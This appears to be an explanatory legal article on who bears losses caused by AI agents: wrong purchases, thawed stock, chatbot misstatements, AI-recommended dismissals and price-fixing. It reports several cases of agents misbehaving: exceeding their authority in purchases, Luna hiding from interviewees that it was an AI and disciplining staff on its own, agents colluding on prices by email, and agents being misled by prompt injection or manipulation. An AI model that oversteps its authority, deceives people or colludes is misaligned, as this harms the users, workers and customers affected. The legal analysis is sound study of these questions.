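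The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. This would rule out an agent with free use of a company's bank account, but might allow one with a small prepaid card. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when the agent needs approval.

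The agencies also want firms to name who is responsible for an agent's errors. A firm could technically follow that advice by naming the employee who clicks "approve". But if that employee has less than a minute for each order, naming them only assigns blame and doesn't make errors less likely.

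## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a bad purchase?

In the United States, the user usually bears the loss unless the shop takes the goods back. Payment rules generally treat a purchase as authorised if the user gave the agent a card, even if the agent ignored its instructions. Users who paid by credit card can sometimes raise a dispute about the goods, which can move the loss to the merchant. Buyers in the EU and the UK can normally return goods bought online without proving that anybody made a mistake. Whether the agent's provider has to compensate the user is largely unsettled.

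Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one $40 printer cartridge, and the agent orders ten. The shop charges $400 and delivers all ten, so the user has spent $360 more than intended. The user can argue with the shop about the contract, with the bank about the payment, and with the agent's provider about the mistake.

### Is there a contract for ten cartridges?

Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* lists New York as the only exception. Section 14, which Massachusetts enacted as *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The user's surprise therefore doesn't prevent a contract for ten.

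The Act's official comments explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. In their example, a computer orders goods when stock runs low, and its orders are treated as the owner's. The drafters mainly had programs with preset instructions in mind, but they also foresaw software that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the Act accordingly.

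Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act, an electronic agent's involvement does not invalidate a contract if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This does not settle the cartridge case, because other law determines when an action is attributable to the user.

That other law includes the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. An agent's actual authority is what the principal allowed, in this case buying one cartridge. Its apparent authority is what the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe it allowed. A user who lets an agent log in to a shop account with a saved card and address gives the shop good reason to believe that the agent may order ten cartridges. If the agent shows the shop a signed mandate for one cartridge, the shop can hardly claim it believed the agent could order ten.

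These rules developed for people and firms. Software is not a legal person in the United States (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026), so it can't owe the shop anything. A court could apply the rules on authority by analogy, or treat the agent as the user's tool and its order as the user's own. Under either approach, the user would probably have to buy ten, unless the law of mistake allows them to void the contract.

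### Why the rule on errors fits badly

Under Section 10 of the Uniform Act, published by the Massachusetts Legislature as *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*, an individual can cancel the effect of an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. The individual must have had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, must report it promptly and return the goods as instructed, and must not have benefited from them.

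This rule would help a user who typed 10 instead of 1 at a checkout with no confirmation page. It helps much less when the user asked for the right quantity and their agent entered the wrong one, because the Act's comments limit the rule to errors by individuals. If the shop displays a confirmation page, it has also provided the opportunity for correction that the rule requires, although only the agent may have seen it.

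The outcome might be different if the shop supplied the agent. A user who typed 10 by mistake into the shop's own assistant would have made an error in dealing with the shop's electronic agent, and could probably cancel the order if the assistant placed it without asking for confirmation.

Another part of section 10 deals with changes to an order. In the comments' example, a buyer orders 100 widgets, but the buyer's computer changes the number to 1,000. The buyer can cancel if both sides agreed to use a procedure that would have detected the change and only the buyer followed it. A shop that agreed to check mandates and then ignored a limit of one cartridge might therefore lose the dispute. But this part covers only changes in transmission between the buyer and the seller, and a court might decide that the agent wrote a new order instead of altering an existing one.

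The user must then rely on the ordinary law of mistake. US courts may release a buyer from a mistaken purchase if the seller had reason to know about the mistake, but a seller would have little reason to suspect one in an order for ten cartridges, which could easily come from a small office. The user would have a better case if the agent had ordered 10,000 for delivery to a flat.

### Mistakes between two programs

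The best-known judgment on mistakes in automated contracts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for when the exchange provided too little price data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

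In April 2017, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update a program that read prices from other exchanges. Soon few offers were left on Quoine's own exchange. Its software then forced two customers who had borrowed ether to buy some at the fallback price set by a trader, B2C2, which was about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

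Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a note from a London barristers' chambers, reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. They found that the programs had formed binding contracts even though nobody knew about the trades in advance. To decide whether B2C2 had exploited a mistake, they considered what its programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had not.

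The Singapore Court of Appeal tied this reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. A language model can give different answers to the same request, and no programmer chose its price in advance, as one did in the Singapore case. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines the law of mistake for such systems.

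However, this gap may not matter in the cartridge case. The Singapore court examined what the side that had not made the mistake knew. Here that side is the shop, and its ordinary checkout program is deterministic. Nobody programs a checkout believing that only mistaken buyers order ten cartridges, so the user would probably lose under the court's test. The gap matters more when the seller also uses a language model, as in Project Vend, because no programmer will have decided how that model should respond to a buyer's mistake.

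The test would cover a seller who planted text telling agents to order ten. It might also cover a shop that learned agents kept misreading its page and left the page unchanged to profit from their orders, since the judges counted knowledge gained after the programming. The user would have another advantage over Quoine's customers, because the common-law rule requires a mistake about a term of the contract, such as the quantity, and not just about the circumstances surrounding it.

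The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. By default, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. However, the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If an agent mistakenly ordered ten cartridges, the order would probably still stand, because the shop would have no reason to suspect an error.

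### Did the user authorise the payment?

Even if the contract is valid, a bank generally has to refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. In US law, the definition of authorisation depends on the payment method.

Regulation E covers debit cards and most other electronic payments from consumers' accounts. BankersOnline's *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or login to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

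The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, applies this exclusion to relatives and co-workers who exceed their authority. Under its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" for the transfers these people make. The user of an agent could object that software is not a "person" who can be given a card, but the bank can reply that if the agent is only a tool, the user started the transfer, so it was never unauthorised.

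Credit cards come under Regulation Z. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special credit card provisions* (2014) treats a use as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder's liability for unauthorised use is normally capped at $50, and is zero when someone without authority orders online using only the card details. However, the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* makes cardholders liable when someone they have allowed to use the card exceeds that authority, so the cap probably does not protect the user who wanted one cartridge.

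It is harder to say who should bear the loss for the eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought for Geoffrey Fowler, because Operator had no actual authority to buy anything. If the card saved in his account was a debit card, his bank could argue that logging Operator in amounted to handing over the card. If it was a credit card, the answer would depend on whether his conduct gave Operator apparent authority under state law.

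The result is different if a criminal runs the agent. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) state that a consumer who is tricked into revealing account details has not "furnished" them, so payments made with them are unauthorised. The result is less clear when planted text misleads a genuine agent (a prompt injection), because the user gave the agent the card willingly. The CFPB's credit-card comment also covers anyone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, but its debit comment does not include those words. A credit-card user might therefore have a somewhat stronger claim after a prompt injection.

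A user who approves each purchase has fewer grounds to dispute it. If a wallet displays "10 cartridges, $400" and the user approves it with a fingerprint, the user has directly authorised that payment, even if they did so carelessly.

### Business payments and wires

For wire transfers and payment orders from businesses, banks rely on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in some form. A customer and its bank can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code. Arizona's version, *Authorized and verified payment orders*, binds the customer to a payment "whether or not authorized" if the agreed procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith.

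If a bank verifies payments with a password and a code, a firm's purchasing agent that holds the password and can read the code will pass the check every time, whether it orders one cartridge or ten. The firm can protect itself by giving the bank written restrictions in advance, such as a ban on payments above $100 from the agent's login. Under Article 4A, the bank must generally follow such restrictions to hold the firm to a payment.

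### Disputing the goods instead

Consumers who authorised a credit-card payment can still report a "billing error" under Regulation Z if they did not accept the goods or the shop did not deliver them as agreed. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.13*, this includes delivery of the wrong quantity, and the consumer doesn't have to complain to the shop first.

The shop received an order for ten cartridges and delivered ten, so it supplied what the contract required, even though the user wanted only one. Refusing the parcel may not help, because the CFPB's example of goods not accepted involves goods that did not match the contract. The user's chances of recovering the money therefore depend on whether the order created a contract for ten.

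The procedure still favours the credit-card user. The user normally has 60 days from the statement to report the error, and can withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. The issuer must finish within two complete billing cycles. If it doesn't, it generally has to credit the user, and it can't take the money back even if stronger evidence turns up later. A separate rule lets users raise claims they have against the merchant, such as mistake, as a defence against the issuer, up to the amount they still owe for the purchase.

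Debit-card users don't have this federal right. *Disputed Territory* (2020), by the credit-union trade association NAFCU, notes that Regulation Z lets people recover money for undelivered goods but Regulation E does not. Visa's and Mastercard's rules allow some debit-card chargebacks, subject to the network's conditions. A firm that pays with a business credit card is protected against unauthorised use but generally can't use the billing-error procedure, which covers consumer credit.

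Mondaq's overview of agent payments warns that people who dislike an agent's choice have a reason to dispute the charge as a delivery problem. When such a dispute succeeds, the merchant usually loses the money, and a merchant with too many chargebacks may face penalties or lose its payment processor.

### Who ends up $360 short?

If the shop refuses to take back the nine extra cartridges, the likely results in the United States are:

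| Payment method | Is the $400 payment authorised? | Can the user recover the $360? | Who probably bears the loss? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debit card | Probably, because the user gave the agent the card | Only if the card network's rules allow a chargeback | User |
| Credit card | Probably, through apparent authority | Possibly, by disputing the goods | User, or merchant if the dispute succeeds |
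| Bank transfer | Probably, because the agent used the user's login or passed the bank's checks | Only from the shop or the agent's provider | User |
| Stablecoin | The wallet's signature is valid | Only from the shop or the agent's provider | User |

The user's real loss is less than $360 if the extra cartridges are useful. A user who prints a lot may use all ten within two years and lose little except the use of the money in the meantime. A user who is about to throw away the printer they fit loses nearly all the money.

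The payment method doesn't change the user's rights against the shop. A stablecoin buyer can make the same argument about mistake as a credit-card buyer, but has no card issuer to hold the money during the dispute. To recover the $360, the buyer may have to sue the shop, possibly in another country.

### Returns in the EU and the UK

EU and UK law gives consumers a simpler remedy for goods bought online. The buyer can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, though the buyer may have to pay return postage. The user could send back all ten cartridges and reorder one, without having to prove what they told the agent.

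The right has exceptions, including custom-made goods and hotel bookings for specific dates, and it does not protect businesses. An agent that booked ten hotel rooms instead of one could therefore cause a loss that the right does not cover. US federal law has no equivalent general right to cancel online purchases, so American buyers depend more on shops' own policies.

Under EU and UK payment rules, whether a payment is authorised depends on whether the payer consented in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must refund unauthorised payments, and a record of the card's use does not by itself prove consent. But if the user authorised an agent to pay, it is unclear whether that consent covers only a specific purchase, such as one cartridge, or any order the agent places.

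The security rules may also help the user catch the mistake before payment. For many online purchases, the buyer has to confirm the amount and the payee with two forms of identification, often in the bank's app. A user who expected to pay €40 might then notice a request for €400, although banks can skip this step for some low-risk payments. In November 2025, EU legislators provisionally agreed on new rules to replace the current payment rules, so some of these details may change.

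### What retailers' terms change

Retailers have begun to state in their terms whether an agent's purchases count as authorized. According to Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, the American retailer Target updated its terms on 22 March 2026, before launching an assistant based on Google's Gemini. If a customer lets the assistant act for them, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you". Customers are responsible for reviewing what the assistant does, and Target does not guarantee that it will act as they intend.

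Target also told reporters that customers can return or exchange these purchases under its usual policy. For the cartridges, this matters more than the clause on authority, because if the customer returns nine unopened cartridges, Target can resell them and the total loss falls from $360 to postage and handling. The policy would help much less with spoiled food or with goods the customer notices only after the return period ends.

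The clause probably strengthens Target's position in a dispute over authority, but it can't remove all of a customer's legal rights. The Uniform Act does not let a shop contract out of the rule on individuals' errors, so the customer who typed 10 by mistake could still rely on that rule. Federal law also gives customers the right to report a billing error to the card issuer, and Target's terms can't remove that right.

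Thubron reports that Walmart likewise warns customers that its assistant can misunderstand them, so they should check their purchases. These retailers choose the assistant, design the checkout and earn money from larger orders, yet they ask customers to catch the assistant's mistakes.

### The case for each party

Another legal article on Mondaq calls purchases like the ten cartridges "misauthorized". The user delegated something, the agent was genuine and the card was valid, but the result was not what the user wanted.

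The argument for making users bear the loss is that they chose the agent, gave it the card and could have set a $50 limit. If they bore none of the loss, they would have little reason to write clear instructions or read approval screens. But users don't usually control how an agent reasons or handles errors, as Olu A (2026) points out in *Contractual Liability In Agentic Commerce*. The paper suggests that users' liability may depend on whether the purchase was a foreseeable result of the authority they gave. A buyer who asks for "some cartridges" should expect the agent to choose how many, and so would have a weaker objection to the quantity than a buyer who asked for one.

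The provider is arguably better placed than the user to bear the loss. It designs the agent, decides when the agent asks for confirmation, and can see the same error across thousands of users and fix it once. It can also spread the loss, which a single user can't do. If one order in 1,000 goes wrong and each bad order loses $360, the provider could cover every loss by charging 36 cents more per order. Providers can object that some users would blame the agent after changing their minds, which would raise the charge for everybody. Providers that bear the loss might also ask users so many questions that the agent saves little time.

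A merchant can take the goods back and resell them, and it is often the only party that can correct a misleading page. If it displayed the price of one cartridge but sold them in packs of ten, it should bear the loss. But if its page was clear, the merchant did nothing wrong and had no way to know what the user had told the agent, so making it pay would force it to insure somebody else's software. Large merchants can negotiate contracts that pass this risk to the agent's provider, according to Mondaq, but small ones often can't.

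Banks and card networks already handle disputes, and they could refuse to serve agents that cause too many. They can also absorb a $360 loss more easily than a household can. However, a bank doesn't see the request for one cartridge. If banks had to refund every disappointing purchase, they would probably block agents' payments or raise their fees. The argument for making a bank bear the loss is much stronger when it agreed to enforce a limit, such as a $50 maximum, and let a larger payment through anyway.

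If a user clearly asks for one cartridge, the shop's page is equally clear, and the agent buys ten, the agent's provider seems the best party to bear the loss. The provider controls the step that failed and can reduce future errors more cheaply than the other parties can. The answer changes if the user approved a screen that showed ten, or if the shop skipped a quantity check it had promised to make.

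### What the courts have decided

No court appears to have decided who pays when a consumer's language-model agent buys more than the consumer requested. According to Mondaq, the question is largely settled between users and banks in the United States, but open between users and providers. The outcome of a claim against a provider would depend on the user's exact words, how the agent interpreted them, which records survive, and any limits on liability in the provider's terms.

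In an August 2026 ruling, the Ninth Circuit treated the user, not Perplexity, as the one who accessed Amazon's computers. A provider might cite this ruling to argue that the user also placed the order for ten cartridges, but the court was interpreting an anti-hacking law and did not consider who should pay for an assistant's mistakes.

Few people will hire a lawyer over $360, and shops and providers can avoid an unfavourable precedent by refunding anyone who persists. The first judgment on who bears the loss may therefore involve a much larger purchase, or many small claims combined in one case.

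## Who answers when an agent harms workers, customers or property?

An agent is not a legal person, so anyone it harms has to bring a claim against a person or firm. The firm that deployed the agent is usually the easiest to hold responsible, especially for what the agent tells customers. New laws in California and the EU make some claims easier, but a business that loses stock or money because of somebody else's agent will often still have to prove that a person or firm was careless.

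### Who controlled what

Suppose the frozen-food warehouse stores fish for a restaurant. The night manager tells the agent to save electricity, the agent sends the controller 18 °C instead of −18 °C, and $100,000 worth of fish thaws. At least five parties had some influence on the result:

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have foreseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse firm (the operator) | Whether to use an agent, its limits and the alarms | That a wrong setting would ruin the stock |
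| Model's developer | The model's training and the published warnings | That models sometimes get numbers wrong, but perhaps not that this one would run a freezer |
| Scaffold's maker | The tool that sent the temperature | That a missing minus sign would be dangerous |
| Controller's maker | The range of settings the controller accepts | That a person or program might enter a wrong one |
| Night manager | The wording of the request | Very little, if the firm had told her the agent was safe |

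The restaurant may have a claim under its storage contract, which may also cap the compensation. Without a contract claim, it would usually have to prove negligence. Under California's general rule, as described in the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property.

American courts sometimes judge care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a warehouse's agent has a 2% chance each year of thawing $100,000 worth of fish, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. The warehouse was probably negligent if it lacked an interlock that would have prevented this for $500 a year. Courts use the formula as a guide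 and rarely have such exact figures.

If a human employee had carelessly mistyped the temperature, the warehouse would normally have to pay, even if it had trained and supervised him well, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. An agent can't be negligent in law, so the restaurant has to show that somebody was careless in building, choosing, limiting or watching it. A careful warehouse might therefore owe nothing when an agent makes the same mistake.

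Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban narrow but targeted. The law does not give the restaurant a new claim, so the restaurant must still prove negligence.

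The warehouse could use the shared-fault rule to make the scaffold's maker pay part of the bill, because the maker's tool accepted a positive temperature for a freezer. Firms also divide these losses by contract. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz that such contracts do not bind consumers or regulators. If the warehouse had promised to cover all of the scaffold maker's losses, a visitor hurt by the equipment could still sue the maker, which would then have to recover the money from the warehouse.

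### False statements to customers

The best-known ruling on AI and customers concerns Air Canada's chatbot. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page of the airline's website that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

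In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the adjudicator treated a chatbot's answer about a reduced fare as negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada denied liability for information given by its representatives, including a chatbot. The adjudicator took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The adjudicator found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The flights would have cost $979.48 at the reduced fare, so the airline owed the $650.88 difference between that and what the customer had paid, plus interest and fees.

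Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. A firm that could show careful testing or produce a clear contract term might have a stronger defense.

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled on a chatbot that wrongly described the two managing directors of Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, as medical specialists. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the website had claimed specialist qualifications for some current and former employees but never for the directors. The chatbot may have confused the directors with those employees. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct.

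The Hamm court ordered the company to stop making the claims, and German law doesn't require proof of fault for such an order. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for their chatbots' statements. That reading fits the Hamm order better than Moffatt's case, where the adjudicator did find fault because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. The German ruling may also be overturned, since the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). In June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States.

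In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim against the provider of an AI application. The application had given him false information about a university campus, promised him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong, and told him to sue, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* and Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* explains that only people and organisations can make a binding promise under Chinese law, and that the judges did not treat the application's promise as the provider's. The user also failed to prove any harm.

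These results can be reconciled because Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own refunds on the airline's own website, whereas the Chinese application was answering a general question about a university its company didn't run. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* points out that an invented policy looks like a real one when it comes through a company's own support channel. Claudius, the shopkeeper in Project Vend, was likewise giving information about its own shop when it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. If a fraudster had opened an account under that name, customers who paid into it would have had a good claim against the shop.

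The requirement of reasonable reliance gives operators some protection from people who manipulate their agents. One customer talked an agent at an Andon Labs machine into selling $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Such a customer could hardly claim to have reasonably believed the offer.

### When an agent recommends a dismissal

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which restricts how employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on such a system for these decisions. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the system's data or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews. If the person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may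 not use that output.

The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, so it did not apply when Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market, recommended dismissing an employee in August 2026. Once it is in force, a similar recommendation would probably count as the output of an automated decision system, because the definition includes recommendations that assist human decisions. Andon Labs staff would have to check the 17 late arrivals against the shop's records. They would also have to tell the employee in writing that they had relied primarily on an automated system and that a person had corroborated its output. The employee could then ask for a description of the data the system had used.

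The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* shows why the check matters. If an AI that reviews timecards identifies an employee as chronically absent, but the employee's file shows protected leave, the employer cannot use the AI's finding. But the law lets the reviewer rely on the same data as the AI. If the shop's clock runs 20 minutes fast, the employee will look late to both Luna and a reviewer who checks only the clock's records.

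Andon Labs could argue that it relied primarily on the attendance record and only secondarily on Luna's opinion. The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over the phrase. But once somebody shows that an automated system was involved, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

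Luna's earlier warnings might cause more trouble than the dismissal. Luna issued them on its own for months, and the ban on relying solely on an automated system covers discipline as well as dismissals. The law doesn't specify whether an informal warning counts as discipline. If it does, each warning could bring a $500 civil penalty. That is a small sum for most firms, but the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also sue for punitive damages and legal fees.

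These rules don't cover much of what Luna did to its staff, including cancelling shifts at short notice and interviewing people without telling them it was AI. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that a broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring, job assignments and evaluations. SB 947 does prohibit using an automated system to break other employment laws, so an employer can't excuse unlawfully unequal pay by saying an agent negotiated it. In Sweden, where the agent Mona runs a café, EU data-protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

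The company that supplies a management agent may be liable too. PYMNTS reports that an American court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The court had not decided whether Workday discriminated.

### Price-fixing between agents

Competition law is harder to apply to agents, because it usually depends on an agreement between firms. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two café owners who agree by email to charge $5 for coffee break it, even if they use software to carry out the agreement, but owners who watch each other's prices and independently raise their own do not.

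Several agents in the simulated Vending-Bench Arena fixed prices by email. If agents running real shops sent such emails, the emails would be strong evidence that the agents had coordinated. Whether the shops' owners had agreed to anything would be less clear if none of them had read the emails. Criminal prosecution would be especially difficult, because prosecutors normally have to prove that a person or company knowingly joined the conspiracy.

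EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of an online booking system messaged travel agencies about a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it or rebutted the presumption with other evidence. A shop owner who finds a cartel invitation in the agent's inbox and does nothing would be in a similar position.

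An operator that never reads its agent's messages may also be liable. In *VM Remonts*, also from 2016, the same court considered a firm whose outside contractor had colluded with the firm's competitors. It held that such a firm is liable if it directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. This reasoning fits agents well, although they are not contractors. An operator that tells an agent to maximise profit, lets it write to competitors and never reads its messages would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen collusion.

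Regulators have concentrated on software that pools competitors' information. RealPage's software recommends rents to competing landlords, and in November 2025 the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement that would restrict the software's use of the landlords' recent private data. Two shops don't share private data merely by running on the same language model. If their agents settle on high prices without communicating, current law offers customers little help, even though they pay as much as they would under a cartel.

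### Injuries and damaged property in the EU

A person injured by a defective product in the EU doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly extends this rule to software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Its introduction includes AI systems, even those that customers use over the internet, and treats their developers as manufacturers. In China, a Hangzhou court treated generative AI as a service, so strict product liability didn't apply, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

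Claimants must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their loss. A court will presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the manufacturer fails to obey a court order to disclose evidence. A home agent setting a freezer to 18 °C would probably count as an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions, but it can't use its terms of sale to avoid liability to the injured person.

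The directive covers only some losses:

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A robot injures a visitor | Yes | Personal injury |
| Food thaws in a family's freezer | Yes | Private property |
| A power fault ruins a laptop used for work and at home | Yes | Only property used exclusively for work is excluded |
| A family's photographs are lost for good | Yes | Private data |
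| A restaurant's fish thaws in a warehouse | No | Business property |
| A shop's customer list is lost | No | Data used for work |
| An agent orders ten printer cartridges instead of one | No | Purely financial loss |

So the restaurant would have to rely on its contract or on national law, which usually requires proving fault, even though its $100,000 loss is far larger than a family's loss from ruined groceries.

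A manufacturer is no less liable for a defect because an attacker helped cause the damage. If planted text makes a home assistant open the windows in a storm and rain ruins the furniture, poor security can count as a defect, and the manufacturer must then pay in full. It may owe less if the owner was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a security alert. It escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but that would be hard to prove for prompt injection, which researchers have studied for years. The introduction to the European Union's rules also says that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes.

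The model's developer and the maker of the finished product can both be liable. If a robot company builds a language model into its robot, the model is a component, and its developer is liable for damage caused by a defect in the model. However, the developer can defend itself by proving that the defect came from the robot's design, for instance because the robot company removed the interlock required by the model's instructions.

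National parliaments have to write these rules into their own laws by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Results will differ somewhat between countries. Finland, for example, doesn't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

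In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who must prove fault. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

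### What insurers cover

A firm's general liability insurance typically covers injuries and damage to other people's property, so it might pay for the restaurant's fish. A firm usually needs a separate policy for professional errors to cover purely financial losses. Insurers have begun to limit both kinds of cover for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A warehouse whose insurer adopts the broadest of these could have no cover for an agent's mistake, even though the same policy would pay if an employee had made it.

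Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy would help if an update made the warehouse's agent less accurate, but it might not cover an error rate that the assessment had already allowed for, such as one dropped minus sign in 10,000. Reed Smith advises firms that sell in the EU to check their policies for gaps in cover for software, lost data and psychological injury.

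### Proposals to change who pays

One proposal, strict liability, would make operators pay for the harm their agents cause even if the operators were careful. Suppose an agent saves a warehouse $3,000 a year in electricity but, even with every reasonable precaution, causes an average of $5,000 a year in damage to customers' goods. Under a negligence rule, the warehouse would owe nothing because it took reasonable care, so it would keep the savings and its customers would bear the damage. Under strict liability, running the agent would lose the warehouse $2,000 a year, so the warehouse would switch it off.

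The Hangzhou court warned that strict liability could hold back innovation, and a small firm might give up a useful agent to avoid a rare but ruinous claim. In 2020, the European Parliament tried to address this concern by proposing strict liability only for operators of high-risk systems, with caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses. Supporters of strict liability can also point out that employers already pay for their employees' careless mistakes, even when they supervise them well, and this has not stopped firms from hiring.

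Others would put more of the burden on developers, who can correct a fault for every customer at once. PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on the theory that its product was defective. But a developer can't inspect every freezer that its model might control. If it had to pay whenever one failed, it might forbid such uses or charge shoppers for risks that warehouses create. The EU's rule for components partly addresses this problem by making the developer pay for defects in the model but not for defects caused by the finished product's design.

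Neither rule helps a victim if the liable firm has no money. Most countries require drivers to carry insurance for this reason, and the European Parliament's 2020 proposal would have required it of operators of high-risk AI. Insurers have little claims history for pricing the risk of agents, and one faulty update could bring thousands of claims at once. Limiting the requirement to machines that can injure people and capping each payout would make the risk easier to insure, but purely financial losses would be left uncovered.

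One radical proposal is to make agents legal persons, as companies are, so that they could own money, sign contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider this for advanced robots, but in 2020 it decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. If agents were legal persons, an operator could give one $100, let it take risks that could cause $100,000 in damage, and leave the victims to sue an agent that couldn't pay them. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring every agent to hold enough capital or insurance, but they could impose the same requirement on operators without making agents legal persons.
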